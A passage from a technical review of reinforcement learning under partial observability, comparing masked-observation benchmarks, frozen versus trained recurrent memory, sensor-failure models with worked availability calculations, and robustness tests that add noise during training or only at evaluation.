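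An earlier configuration of the same agent averaged −396 and −518 over the same period. Tan and Xu corrected several settings, and the decisive correction was updating the policy every ten steps instead of every step. Changes to the training procedure therefore shifted the score by about 1,300 points, compared with 71 for changing which readings were hidden.

HalfCheetah gives no reward for standing still, so its scores are easier to interpret. The particle-filter agent did well there without velocities but poorly without positions. Tan and Xu suggest that errors in its learned model matter more when the missing readings are important for predicting the next few steps. On Hopper and Walker2d, the agent was broadly competitive with a recurrent version of SAC and usually ahead of a recurrent PPO agent early in training. Tan and Xu don't claim that this lead would last in longer runs.

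### Recurrent networks with frozen memory

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) asked whether the memory needs training. They gave the recurrent units fixed random weights and trained only the ordinary layers before and after these units, which hold about half of the agent's parameters.

The linear recurrent unit (LRU), one of the two networks, shows why a random memory can be useful. At each step, every memory cell multiplies its old content by a fixed factor and adds a fixed mixture of the new inputs. A cell with a small factor mostly reflects recent readings, while a cell with a factor close to 1 reflects a longer stretch of the past.

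Suppose that two cells hold such fading averages of the cart's position, with factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and the cart moves at a steady speed. The average age of the readings in a cell with factor λ is λ/(1 − λ) steps, which is one step for the first cell and four for the second. The difference between the two cells is therefore the distance that the cart covers in three steps. A trained layer only has to subtract one cell from the other and rescale the result to obtain the velocity. With enough random factors, some pair of cells will do. (The LRU's factors are in fact complex numbers, so its memory can oscillate as well as fade.)

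Adding up velocities to get a position is harder for this kind of memory. An exact sum needs a factor of 1, but the LRU's factors always have a size below 1, so old velocities gradually fade from the total.

Wang and colleagues trained PPO agents on seven masked control tasks, with ten runs of 60 million steps each. The table gives the mean returns for the two tasks with a ball in a cup, the two with a running cheetah, and all seven together. The returns cannot exceed 1,000.

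| Task | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, positions only | 777 | 876 | 975 | 971 |
| Ball in cup, velocities only | 972 | 967 | 970 | 677 |
| Cheetah, positions only | 838 | 770 | 900 | 680 |
| Cheetah, velocities only | 907 | 897 | 911 | 845 |
| Mean of all seven | 832 | 792 | 843 | 773 |

The frozen LRU kept 95% of the trained LRU's mean return, and the frozen GRU kept 92% of the trained GRU's. However, freezing the GRU lowered the mean return by 24% on the position-only cheetah and by 30% on the velocity-only ball in cup. The ten returns on that ball in cup task had a standard deviation of 467, which is what one would see if seven runs scored about 970 and three scored almost nothing. The trained LRU's mean return of 777 on the position-only ball in cup similarly fits eight successes and two failures. Some of the apparent differences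 in memory may therefore come from how many runs never learned the task.

The cheetah does slightly better without positions than without velocities in all four columns. Farr and colleagues found the opposite on HalfCheetah, a similar robot in a different set of tasks, as did Tan and Xu. The visible forward speed may explain the difference, though it was also visible in their velocity-only tasks. Much longer training may also have given the cheetah agents here time to learn to do without positions. The results do not support a general ranking of the two masks.

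In a separate set of cart-pole tasks, memory made up almost completely for hidden readings, but it made up for added noise only at the easy level. At the three difficulty levels, agents with a trained GRU scored 1.00, 0.97 and 1.00 without noise, and 0.99, 0.67 and 0.41 with it. Agents without memory scored between 0.17 and 0.46 in all six cases.

### Do masked tasks measure how well an agent copes?

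Wang and colleagues tested neither a memoryless agent nor an agent with the full state on their masked robot tasks. The other two experiments from 2026 also lacked both kinds of agent, so none of the three can show how much the mask reduced performance or how much of that loss memory recovered. Tao and colleagues ran both kinds.

| Experiment | Training steps | Runs per setting | Memoryless agent with mask | Agent with full state |
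|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 50 million | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Farr and colleagues | 2 million | 5 | No | No |
| Tan and Xu | About 50,000 | 5 (3 for their Ant agent) | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 million | 10 | No | No |

Tao and colleagues' findings led them to doubt that most masked robot tasks are good tests. They start from the premise that a benchmark for partial observability should reward agents only for coping with missing information.

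They then argue that if missing information holds an agent back, supplying it should raise the agent's score. A good benchmark should therefore be memory improvable, meaning that agents with more information score clearly higher than otherwise similar agents with less. If there is no such gap, an algorithm's high score must come from something other than coping with missing information.

Their version of the game Battleship illustrates the idea. Four ships of lengths 5, 4, 3 and 2 lie hidden on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent fires at one square per turn and may not fire at the same square twice. Each shot costs 1 point, and sinking the whole fleet earns 100. Tao and colleagues distinguish three levels of information:

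- The agent learns only whether its last shot hit. It has to remember where it has already fired and what happened there.
- The agent sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. They call this perfect memory, because no further detail from the past could help.
- The agent also sees the ships.

An agent that sees the ships needs 14 shots and scores 86. One that fires at random needs about 94 shots on average and scores about 6. An agent with the least information can in principle learn to match one with perfect memory, but it cannot be expected to reach 86, because its history doesn't show where untouched ships are. The perfect-memory score is therefore the sensible upper limit for a memory agent. Tao and colleagues took this limit for their benchmark from a program that calculates where the remaining ships are likely to be.

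The same distinction applies to the cart. If the agent sees exact positions but not velocities, perfect memory lets it recover the full state, since it can calculate velocity from two positions. Perfect memory isn't enough when the agent sees only exact velocities, because the starting position remains unknown. An agent with the full state would outperform every possible memory policy on this second task, so the size of the gap wouldn't measure how good a policy's memory was.

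On robot tasks such as position-only Ant and Walker, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with masked observations beat memoryless agents with the full state more often than not. This is surprising because the mask hides information. They conclude that on most of these tasks, agents struggle with something other than a lack of information.

Extra information cannot lower the best achievable return, so this result must come from how well the agents learned. But the agents differ in both their information and their network. The invented scores below show why this matters.

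| | Masked observation | Full state |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Recurrent network | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The recurrent agent with the mask scores 1,000 points more than the memoryless agent with the full state because the recurrent network learns better with or without the mask. The mask still lowers the score by 2,000 points with one network and 1,000 with the other, so the task has the gap that memory improvability requires.

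Some evidence suggests that this happened. On velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah, Tao and colleagues also trained recurrent agents with the full state, because these performed better than memoryless ones. They did the same in RockSample, the rover task, even where the observation already included everything the rover had learned. Their recurrent agents also received the previous action, which may have helped a little.

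With the stronger ceiling, a recurrent agent that sees the full state, velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah did show the required gap. Given masked observations, three kinds of memory agent scored above the memoryless agent but below that ceiling. Tao and colleagues therefore kept both tasks in their benchmark, POBAX. They kept no robot task that hides only velocities, and they note that a few past steps are enough to recover the velocities in such tasks. On the wider set of masked robots, their full-state agents were all memoryless, so position-only Ant and Walker might also pass with a recurrent ceiling.

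The finding still undermines the common inference that a recurrent agent has recovered the missing information if it does as well with a mask as an ordinary agent does with the full state. The recurrent agent may have recovered very little and learned everything else better.

### Network width and parallel environments

Tao and colleagues give two examples of settings that can change a score without changing what the agent observes. One is the width of the network, meaning the number of units in each hidden layer. On velocity-only Walker, performance improved as the width rose from 32 to 64 to 256, although the second increase helped less than the first. A new algorithm with a wider network than its rivals may therefore seem better at handling hidden positions when it only has more capacity.

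The other setting is the number of copies of the environment that run in parallel during training. They compared 64 and 256 copies in a small maze, not on a masked robot, with the same total number of steps. By default, each copy contributes 128 steps between updates, so a run of 10 million steps with 64 copies has about 1,200 rounds of updates, each based on roughly 8,000 steps. With 256 copies, it has about 300 rounds of roughly 33,000 steps each. Fewer updates on larger and more varied batches generally gave better results.

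Both experiments used only five runs per setting, but there is good evidence elsewhere for the problem they point to. Tan and Xu's Ant agent, with its swing of about 1,300 points, is a more extreme example. Tao and colleagues recommend choosing such general settings once for each task and using them for every algorithm. They still tune settings such as the learning rate separately for each algorithm, because the best value can differ.

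Earlier Battleship results from POPGym, a collection of memory tasks, implied that memory does not help in that game. Tao and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to differences in testing method and in how thoroughly each group tuned its settings. If they are right, the same game can pass or fail the test for memory improvability depending on how well the agents were trained, so a missing gap may reflect the training rather than the task.

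### What can be said for masked tasks

Masked tasks remain useful for practical reasons. Researchers can remove the velocities from an existing simulator's observations with a few lines of code, without designing a maze or an opponent. For many tasks, as with the cart, they can also calculate in advance what a policy with a good memory could recover.

Researchers have used the same robots and the same two masks for years, but this does little to make scores comparable across papers. The experiments above range from 50,000 to 60 million training steps and use different simulators and reward scales, so even two Ant scores are hard to compare. Comparisons within one experiment, with the same network and training, are much safer.

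The purpose of the test also matters. Tao and colleagues want benchmarks that show which memory algorithms are better, so a task that every algorithm solves by comparing two positions is a poor choice for them. But for someone who wants to know whether a walking robot can do without velocity sensors, it would be useful to learn that almost any memory is enough.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents with frozen, random memory networks kept 92% to 95% of the mean return, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned what to remember. This supports the complaint that masked robots are a narrow test of memory. The result does not show that the agents can do without memory, because a frozen network still carries information from the past and the experiment had no memoryless agent for comparison.

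The result also extends beyond masked robots. On a Battleship task with images as observations, the frozen LRU scored 0.75 and the trained one 0.58. If a random memory's success is a reason to dismiss masked tasks, it is equally a reason to doubt Battleship, which Tao and colleagues use as their model of a good test. Some tasks do seem to need a trained memory, though. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting.

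Testing a frozen network could also help explain why recurrent agents with masks beat memoryless agents with the full state. An experimenter could train memoryless, frozen and fully trained recurrent agents, each with and without the mask. If the frozen network also beat the memoryless one when both received the full state, its advantage could not come from learning what to remember, and would more likely come from the shape of the network or the way it trains. None of these experiments included that comparison on the masked robots.

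## Losing random parts of the observation

A policy that never receives velocities can learn to act without them, because they are missing at every step. Real sensors more often fail for a while and then recover. Testers imitate this by hiding readings at random, so the policy has to handle gaps it cannot predict. The tester must decide which readings disappear together, how long they stay hidden and what the policy receives in their place.

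### Which readings disappear, and for how long

Suppose each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings is missing half the time. If the tester hides the whole observation, the policy receives no readings at about 500 of an episode's 1,000 steps. If each reading drops out independently, the policy loses the same number of readings overall but still receives eight or nine at a typical step, and all 17 are missing together only about once in 131,000 steps. Partial losses are easier to cope with when the readings overlap in what they measure. Sensors that share a cable or a power supply are an intermediate case, because they fail together while the others keep working.

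A sensor's availability is the long-run fraction of time steps at which it delivers its reading. To describe outages as well, a simple model uses two probabilities. A working sensor fails at the next step with probability f, and a failed one recovers with probability r. Its availability is then r/(f + r), and an average outage lasts 1/r steps. Very different failures can have the same availability:

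| f | r | Availability | Average outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 1.7 steps |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% | 17 steps |
| 0.004 | 0.006 | 60% | 167 steps |

In the first row, a sensor's chance of working doesn't depend on whether it worked at the previous step. A cart that moves at 1 m/s and acts every 0.05 seconds travels 8 cm during an average outage in that row and 83 cm during one in the second row. By the end of the longer outage, a remembered position is of little use.

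A tester can also choose a random mask at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. The missing readings don't return during the episode, so the policy has to infer them from the sensors that still work. This is harder than using the same mask in every episode, because the policy must handle any combination of missing readings, and 17 readings allow 131,072 combinations.

Losses can also depend on where the agent is. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) randomly placed rectangular zones in a 10 × 10 m maze where a robot's camera image turned completely black. The length of an outage therefore depended on how the robot moved, and driving straight on could end it sooner than stopping. DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, generally did better under these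 losses than PPO, a recurrent version of PPO, and TD3.

### Fillers and mask indicators

A neural network needs a number in every input, so the tester has to replace each missing value with one. Zero is the usual choice, but it can mislead the policy. For the cart, a velocity of zero means it is standing still, so the policy may push when it should brake. For Hopper, which stands about 1.25 m tall, a torso height of zero would mean the robot is lying on the ground.

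If the program normalises the readings before inserting the zero, the zero stands for the reading's running mean. Hopper then appears to have an average height, which is usually a much smaller error than a height of zero. "Failed sensors return zero" is therefore an incomplete description of a test, as is "σ = 0.1", because neither specifies whether the change is made before or after normalisation.

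Another option is to repeat the last reading, which works well for short outages. At 1 m/s, the cart's position is wrong by only 5 cm after one step but by a metre after 20 steps, when the mean may be the better guess. Repeating a reading also gives a feed-forward policy a small memory, stored in the test program. A policy with its own memory may therefore have less of an advantage over a feed-forward policy than when missing readings are replaced with zeros.

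The tester can also give the policy a mask indicator, an extra input for each sensor that is 1 if the sensor is working and 0 if it has failed. Without it, the policy has to detect a failure as well as cope with it. Replacing missing readings with zero makes some failures detectable, since a continuous reading is almost never exactly zero, but a network whose output changes smoothly will treat 0 and 0.001 nearly alike. If they are replaced with the sensor's last reading instead, only a policy with memory can detect that the value has stopped changing.

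Like any extra information, an indicator cannot lower the best possible return. Whether the test is more realistic with or without one depends on the fault. A lost network connection is easy to detect, but a sensor stuck at a plausible value may not be. Scores obtained with and without the indicator are not comparable.

### Flickering screens and dropped sensors

In an early test of random loss in deep reinforcement learning, Hausknecht and Stone (2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*) blanked the whole screen in Atari games with probability 0.5 at each step, independently of the previous step. They started from a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They made a recurrent version by replacing one layer with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common recurrent network.

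In Flickering Pong, the ordinary network received the last ten screens at once. The recurrent network received one screen at a time and learned from ten-step sequences, so both had the same history. Ten screens are usually enough to determine the ball's velocity, which requires at least two visible screens. The chance that fewer than two are visible is about 1% with ten screens, compared with 31% with the four-screen stack that DQN normally used.

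In Flickering Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and the ordinary network averaged −9.9. But over ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic benefit from recurrence. In Beam Rider, the ordinary network scored 1,686 and the recurrent one 618.

Some of these games were also poor tests of which network copes better with missing information, because hiding half the screens did not clearly lower the scores. In Asteroids, both networks scored between 1,010 and 1,070 whether they trained and played with the flicker or without it. In Centipede, both had higher averages with the flicker, though the scores varied widely.

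*On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) later used flickering games to test a recurrent network that also receives its own past actions. Past actions are valuable when the screen is blank because they are the only new information the agent has. In Pong, an agent that remembers where its paddle was and how it has moved it since can work out where the paddle is now.

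In 2021, Meng and colleagues tested the effect of random observation losses on simulated robots. *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) describes their agent, LSTM-TD3, which adds LSTM layers to TD3's policy and to the network that estimates future reward. These layers process a fixed number of past observations and actions instead of the whole episode, which makes training faster. LSTM-TD3 outperformed ordinary TD3 and the other algorithms tested when the agent lost one reading or the entire observation with a set probability.

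The Real-World RL suite, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, has separate settings for the probability of a sensor failure and how many steps it lasts. During a failure, a component of the observation either drops to zero or stays stuck at its last value. They varied the probability from 0 to 0.7 and the duration from 0 to 50 steps. Both types of failure substantially reduced final performance.

The failure probability alone gives a poor idea of how much the policy loses. If a sensor can fail again only after recovering, a failure probability p and a duration of k steps give an availability of (1 − p)/(1 − p + pk). The suite's three difficulty levels then look like this:

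| Level | Probability of failure per step | Duration | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | 1 step | 99% |
| Medium | 0.05 | 5 steps | 79% |
| Hard | 0.10 | 10 steps | 47% |

At the hard level, a failure probability of 10% thus hides each reading more than half the time. Availability and duration also change together between levels, so a drop in score from easy to hard could come from either or both. The wider range of settings allows a better comparison. By the same formula, availability is 66% with a probability of 0.01 and 50-step outages, and 70% with a probability of 0.3 and one-step outages, so most of the difference in score between those two settings would come from the length of the outages.

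### A model of sensors that fail in groups

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, combined individual and group failures in one model. Each sensor i has a status zᵢ, which is 1 when its own hardware works and 0 when it does not. Each group j has a status yⱼ for whatever its members share, such as a power line. A reading from sensor i in group j gets through only if both are working:

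xᵢ = zᵢ · yⱼ

Each z and each y switches on and off according to its own failure and recovery probabilities, as in the two-probability model above. Because the two layers are independent, a reading's availability is the product of the two layers' availabilities.

In the experiments, the sensors formed three groups. An individual sensor failed with probability 0.01 and recovered with probability 0.90, while a group failed with probability 0.55 and recovered with probability 0.90. The availability of each reading is therefore

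(0.90/0.91) × (0.90/1.45) = 0.989 × 0.621 ≈ 0.61

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues describe the setting as having an effective recovery rate of 60%, but their formula for that rate gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the 60% must be the availability.

These probabilities make the failures very brief, although the paper presents them as persistent in time. A failed group has only a 0.10 probability of staying failed at the next step, so the average outage lasts 1/0.90, or about 1.1 steps. Groups are down 38% of the time overall, and if they failed independently at each step with that probability, outages would last 1.6 steps on average. The simulated failures are therefore less persistent than independent ones, and a group is more likely to work right after a failed step than it is overall.

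This also changes how much memory the task needs. At any step, there is a 96% chance that a given group worked at that step or the one before, so a policy that remembers one previous observation nearly always has a reading at most one step old. A feed-forward policy could get much the same benefit if the tester filled gaps with the last reading, but the experiments filled them with zeros after normalisation and included a mask indicator.

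The results are therefore evidence about frequent, very short losses that affect many readings together. They provide little evidence about a sensor that sends no data for a second or a minute. The model can also produce these longer losses. Dividing both group probabilities by ten, to 0.055 and 0.09, would leave the availability unchanged and lengthen the average group outage to 11 steps.

### The bound on the average loss

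Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the loss that missing readings cause. They compare the action that a policy would choose with all its readings to the one it chooses with some of them set to zero. At each step, the loss is the resulting difference in expected future reward, counted as positive in either direction. Adding up these losses with later steps discounted gives a total S, whose mean μ satisfies

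μ ≤ L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ) · Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ) hᵢ

The symbols have these meanings:

- πᵢ is the availability of sensor i, so 1 − πᵢ is the fraction of steps at which its reading is missing.
- hᵢ is the average size of that reading, ignoring its sign. Replacing a reading of 2 with zero changes the input by 2.
- L_π limits how strongly the policy reacts to its input. If the input changes by a total of 1, the distribution of actions shifts by at most L_π.
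- L_Q limits how much the action matters. If the action changes by 1, the expected future reward changes by at most L_Q.
- γ is the discount factor, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the losses of all future steps.

On average, missing readings change the input by Σ(1 − πᵢ)hᵢ per step. This changes the action by at most L_π times that amount, and the future reward by at most L_Q times the change in action. For a cart with two normalised readings of average size 0.8, each available 61% of the time, the sum is 2 × 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.62. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the limit on the change in reward is 62 · L_Q · L_π. Raising the availability to 80% would lower it to 32 · L_Q · L_π.

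Outage length and correlation between sensors may affect the loss even though neither appears in this formula. The formula gives only an upper bound, and the true loss may depend heavily on outage length while staying below it. The bound can also be very high. In Hopper, a small change in one action can decide whether the robot falls, so L_Q is probably large.

The derivation also assumes that a sensor's status is independent of the robot's state. This is doubtful when outages last several steps, because a robot that has gone without velocity readings for a while is more likely to be off balance. Blackout zones like those of Wisniewski and colleagues violate the assumption. Using the largest possible size of each reading instead of its average would make the assumption unnecessary, but would raise the ceiling further.

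Persistence does affect a second part of the theorem, which limits how far the total loss in a single run can exceed its mean. This margin grows with the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps until the starting condition of the robot and its sensors stops affecting their state. Its cap corresponds to losing every reading at its largest possible size at every step. With γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the margin reaches the cap when τ is about nine steps. For failures that persist longer than that, the theorem's limit on a single run is no tighter than the worst case.

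Another limitation of the bound is that it favours policies that react weakly to their input. A policy that ignores its observations has L_π = 0 and loses nothing, however poor its score. The bound also covers only policies that act on the current observation alone, so it cannot explain why some memory policies in the experiments did better than others.

### Why the transformer did best

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained PPO agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, once with all readings and once with the simulated failures. They mention eight agents but name seven: a feed-forward network, three recurrent networks (a GRU, an LRU and LinOSS, which is based on oscillating memory cells), and three that use attention (a standard transformer, UniTS and Gated Transformer-XL). They trained each agent for one million steps with each of eight random seeds, and used 100 episodes across the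 seeds for evaluation.

When all readings were available, the feed-forward network often scored highest, although the transformer won on HalfCheetah. When some were lost, every agent scored lower, and the transformer had the highest median on all four robots. The feed-forward network's scores dropped the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. The recurrent agents and Gated Transformer-XL occasionally beat the feed-forward network by a small margin, but they often did poorly and had more episodes with very low returns. UniTS underperformed throughout. On Ant, memory did not consistently improve returns for most of the agents that had it.

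Their explanation is that a transformer can directly access whichever past observations contain the missing readings, while a recurrent network updates its memory at every step, even when the input is incomplete. UniTS processes each reading's history separately before combining the histories, which may make it harder to learn how the joints move together.

This is plausible, but the recurrent agents more likely struggled because they had not learned to use their memory well after one million steps. Recurrent agents did well on masked robots in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, where training lasted at least 50 times as long. The short outages also suggest that forgetting was not the problem, since the agents needed to remember a reading for only a step or two. Even the frozen recurrent networks in Wang and colleagues' experiment could probably have done that.

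The setup may also have favoured the transformer. All agents used the same PPO settings, including the learning rate, which Tao and colleagues recommend tuning for each algorithm. The recurrent networks had four layers and the transformer had two. On the harder robots, the memory agents trailed the feed-forward network even when no sensor failed, which suggests they were harder to train in general. The experiment shows that this transformer learned best under these conditions, but not that recurrent networks are worse at handling missing readings.

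### A tokamak controller with broken sensors

In a tokamak, magnetic fields hold a hot plasma inside a ring-shaped vessel. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a policy to control the plasma's shape in the DIII-D tokamak. The policy has 146 inputs, including 114 magnetic readings that may be missing because of hardware faults or calibration problems. The rest, such as the coil currents and the target shape, are always present.

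At the start of each training episode, each of the 114 readings was dropped with probability 0.3. The same mask applied for the whole episode, which lasted up to one second, or 1,000 steps. Dropped readings were replaced with the running mean, and the remaining readings were multiplied by 1/0.7, about 1.43, to keep the expected size of the input the same. The policy is a feed-forward network and received no mask indicator, so it had to compensate for missing readings using only the pattern of readings at the current step. This is feasible because many sensors surround the same plasma and their readings overlap.

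To test the policy in simulation, they masked the 33 of 114 sensors that were broken at DIII-D. They compared policies trained with four dropout probabilities to an "oracle" trained on this mask. The shape error is the average distance between eight points on the plasma's boundary and their targets. The table also gives the average number of readings missing during training, which follows from the dropout probability.

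| Training | Missing readings in training | Mean shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout 0.1 | About 11 | 5.4 cm |
| Dropout 0.3 | About 34 | 4.1 cm |
| Dropout 0.5 | About 57 | 3.9 cm |
| Oracle | 33, always the same | 3.4 cm |

With dropout of 0.1, the number of missing readings has a standard deviation of about three, so as many as 33 were almost never missing in training. The policy trained with 0.5 had a slightly lower mean error than the one trained with 0.3, but the policies trained with 0.5 and 0.7 both lost control of the intended plasma configuration for some target shapes. Sorokin and colleagues therefore preferred 0.3. This policy is 0.7 cm less accurate than the oracle, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which sensors will be broken.

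Another comparison in the paper complicates this account. To study other parts of their method, they trained agents without dropout and tested them on the same broken-sensor mask. The complete agent in that group had a shape error of 4.0 cm, about the same as with dropout of 0.3. If no dropout works as well as 0.3, it is hard to see why 0.1 should be much worse than both. They made only one training run for each dropout probability, so chance differences between runs may explain part of this pattern and part of the oracle's lead.

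The policy also controlled the real machine in two manoeuvres, with a mask that operators fixed before each shot. In one shot, the position error of the x-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, was 6.9 cm, compared with 2.8 cm in an independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suspect a systematic offset in the raw magnetic readings. Training with missing readings may not prepare a policy for readings that are present but consistently wrong. Sorokin and colleagues have not yet trained policies for sensors that fail in the middle of a shot.

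### Blank observations without a warning

In *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), a robot arm loses its whole observation at random steps. The policy then receives a vector of zeros, with no indicator that the observation is missing. The method first trains a memory network on expert demonstrations from several tasks, partly by making it reconstruct the observations, and then trains a policy for each task on top of this network. One version uses an LSTM, and another uses a simpler recurrent network that Noronha and Liang call a state-space model.

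Noronha and Liang report that the method keeps up to 80% of its peak performance when only half the observations arrive. Their detailed results, from three random seeds, support this for only one of three tasks. The table gives success rates with all observations and with half of them.

| Task | State-space memory | LSTM memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a plate | 95% → 9% | 51% → 5% | 46% → 1% |
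| Pressing a handle | 82% → 7% | 48% → 3% | 39% → 1% |
| Closing a drawer | 54% → 62% | 72% → 66% | 64% → 37% |

The memory agents beat the memoryless one at half availability in every task, but on two tasks every agent almost always failed. At 80% availability, the state-space version slid the plate successfully in 45% of episodes and the memoryless agent in 24%. But the state-space version also started with a much higher success rate. Both kept about half of their original rate, so memory did not reduce the relative loss on this task. Memory did reduce it on the handle task, where the state-space version kept 76% of its original success rate and the memoryless agent kept 52%.

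Noronha and Liang suggest that closing a drawer is robust because the robot can still rely on its joint sensors and contact forces between visual observations. This does not fit their description of the test, in which zeros replace the whole observation, including the joint positions. Perhaps closing a drawer needs fewer corrections, so an arm already moving in the right direction can often finish without usable observations.

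The severity of the other two failures is surprising, because with independent losses at 50%, the average outage lasts only two steps. A policy that kept acting on its last real observation might have done considerably better. A memoryless agent that filled gaps this way would have been a useful comparison, as in Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' experiments.

### Rejecting readings that look wrong

An agent can also decide which readings to ignore. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) do this with a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. The agent predicts the current situation from its memory and last action, then revises the prediction using its sensor readings. Surprise is the size of this revision, measured as a distance between the probability distributions before and after it.

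When surprise is abnormally high, the agent looks for a subset of sensors that lowers it and ignores the rest. Trying every subset of n sensors takes 2ⁿ comparisons, so the method uses a faster search, which usually performed about as well. Training drops sensors at random so that a missing sensor is not itself surprising. The tests, in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, used noise, glare, unstable contrast and delayed images. As more sensors failed, the method generally scored higher than the alternatives. At least one sensor always stayed clean, so the tests did not cover an agent with no reliable input.

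An agent with a single sensor can't switch to another when an image is corrupted. In one method, the agent rejects any image too unlike those its model can reconstruct and acts on its own prediction until an acceptable image arrives. This treats a noisy observation as a missing one. In a four-lane driving task, this method scored highest under every type of corruption tested. Across the methods compared, corrupting a larger share of the images generally did more harm than making each corruption stronger.

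Delayed images were harder to handle. In the tests with several sensors, every method performed worse when sensors repeated old frames. This may be because an old frame looks normal and differs only slightly from the model's prediction, so it causes little surprise. An agent could also make the opposite error and reject a correct image because it is surprising. If a pedestrian steps into the road, an agent that trusts its prediction over its camera might ignore the image that shows the pedestrian.

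## Disturbance during training and disturbance only in testing

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained their agents with the same kind of sensor failures used in evaluation. Rodić trained a PPO policy on CartPole with exact readings and added noise only afterwards, and the policy's return fell from nearly 500 to about 160. The two results therefore measure different kinds of robustness.

### What each design can show

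A train-and-test disturbance is present both while the policy learns and while the tester evaluates it. A test-only disturbance appears only in evaluation, after the policy has trained without it. With clean evaluation included, there are four combinations:

| | Evaluated without noise | Evaluated with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | Clean return | Test-only disturbance |
| Trained with noise | Side effects of noise on learning | Train-and-test disturbance |

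A test-only disturbance shows how a trained policy reacts to conditions absent from its training, such as a sensor that starts to wear out after the robot leaves the factory. For example, *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents for a million steps, saved the policies, and then added Gaussian noise to the observations.

Disturbing observations in both training and testing shows how well an algorithm can learn to act with poor observations. This suits noise the designer knows about in advance, for instance from a sensor's data sheet. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), a simulated robot navigates with 64 distance readings, each of which contains Gaussian noise in both training and testing. Two existing algorithms improved a little under mild noise and failed as it grew, while the paper's own method declined more gradually. Because these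 policies were trained with the noise, the result gives little evidence of how any of them would handle noise that was absent from training.

Many tests fall between these two cases. Pei and colleagues trained their robotic hand with 1 cm of noise and tested it with up to 3 cm, so the tests used the same type of noise as training but up to three times as much.

### Splitting the fall in return

To separate the loss that no policy could avoid from the loss due to the policy under test, write R for a return without noise and R′ for a return with it, π for that policy, and a star for the best return that any policy could achieve. Then

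R(π) − R′(π) = (R\* − R′\*) + (R′\* − R′(π)) − (R\* − R(π))

- R\* − R′\* is the unavoidable loss, which even the best policy for the noisy task would suffer.
- R′\* − R′(π) is the avoidable loss, by which the policy falls short of that best policy.
- R\* − R(π) is the policy's shortfall without noise. It comes off the total because a policy that was already poor has less to lose.

For a policy that is optimal without noise, the last term is zero, so the fall equals the unavoidable loss plus the avoidable loss.

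Suppose a prize is placed on the left or the right with equal probability and stays there. The policy receives three readings of the side, one after another, and then guesses. A correct guess earns 1. Without noise, every reading is correct, so a policy that follows the latest reading earns 1. With noise, each reading is correct with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the same policy earns 0.6 on average.

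A policy that remembers all three readings can go with the majority. It is right if all three readings are correct or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With three readings, any policy loses at least 0.352. The original policy lost 0.4, so only 0.048 of its loss came from ignoring the history.

The split changes if the policy gets more readings before it has to guess:

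| Readings | Best possible return | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss of a policy that follows the latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.083 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 | 0.246 |

The policy scores 0.6 in every row, so a tester cannot tell from the score alone whether the policy is as good as possible or is wasting most of its evidence. The split between avoidable and unavoidable loss also depends on which policies the tester compares this one with. If the tester allows only policies without memory, the best of them scores 0.6 and the whole loss becomes unavoidable.

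Training on exact readings does not favor the majority rule, because the latest reading is always right. When noise is added only in testing, we should therefore expect some avoidable loss even from a good learning algorithm. Judging policies by their losses alone can also be misleading, because a policy that always guesses left earns 0.5 with or without noise and so loses nothing.

For a robot, nobody can calculate the best possible return under noise, but experiments can put limits on it. If another policy gets a higher return than the tested one under the same noise, at least that difference was avoidable loss. The better policy may be an agent trained with the noise, or the same policy with a filter in front of it. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, a filter brought the performance of a flow controller close to that of one trained with TD3 without retraining, so the readings still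 contained much of what the controller needed. Failing to find a better policy proves much less, because training may have gone badly.

### Robust-Gymnasium

Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, supports both designs. Its modules for changing a task are called disruptors, and there are three kinds:

| Disruptor | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The state or the reward that the agent receives | Gaussian noise on every reading |
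| Action | The action, after the policy has chosen it | Gaussian noise on the motor commands |
| Environment | The robot's body or its surroundings | Gravity drawn from between 9.81 and 19.82, or a torso lengthened from 0.3 to 0.5 |

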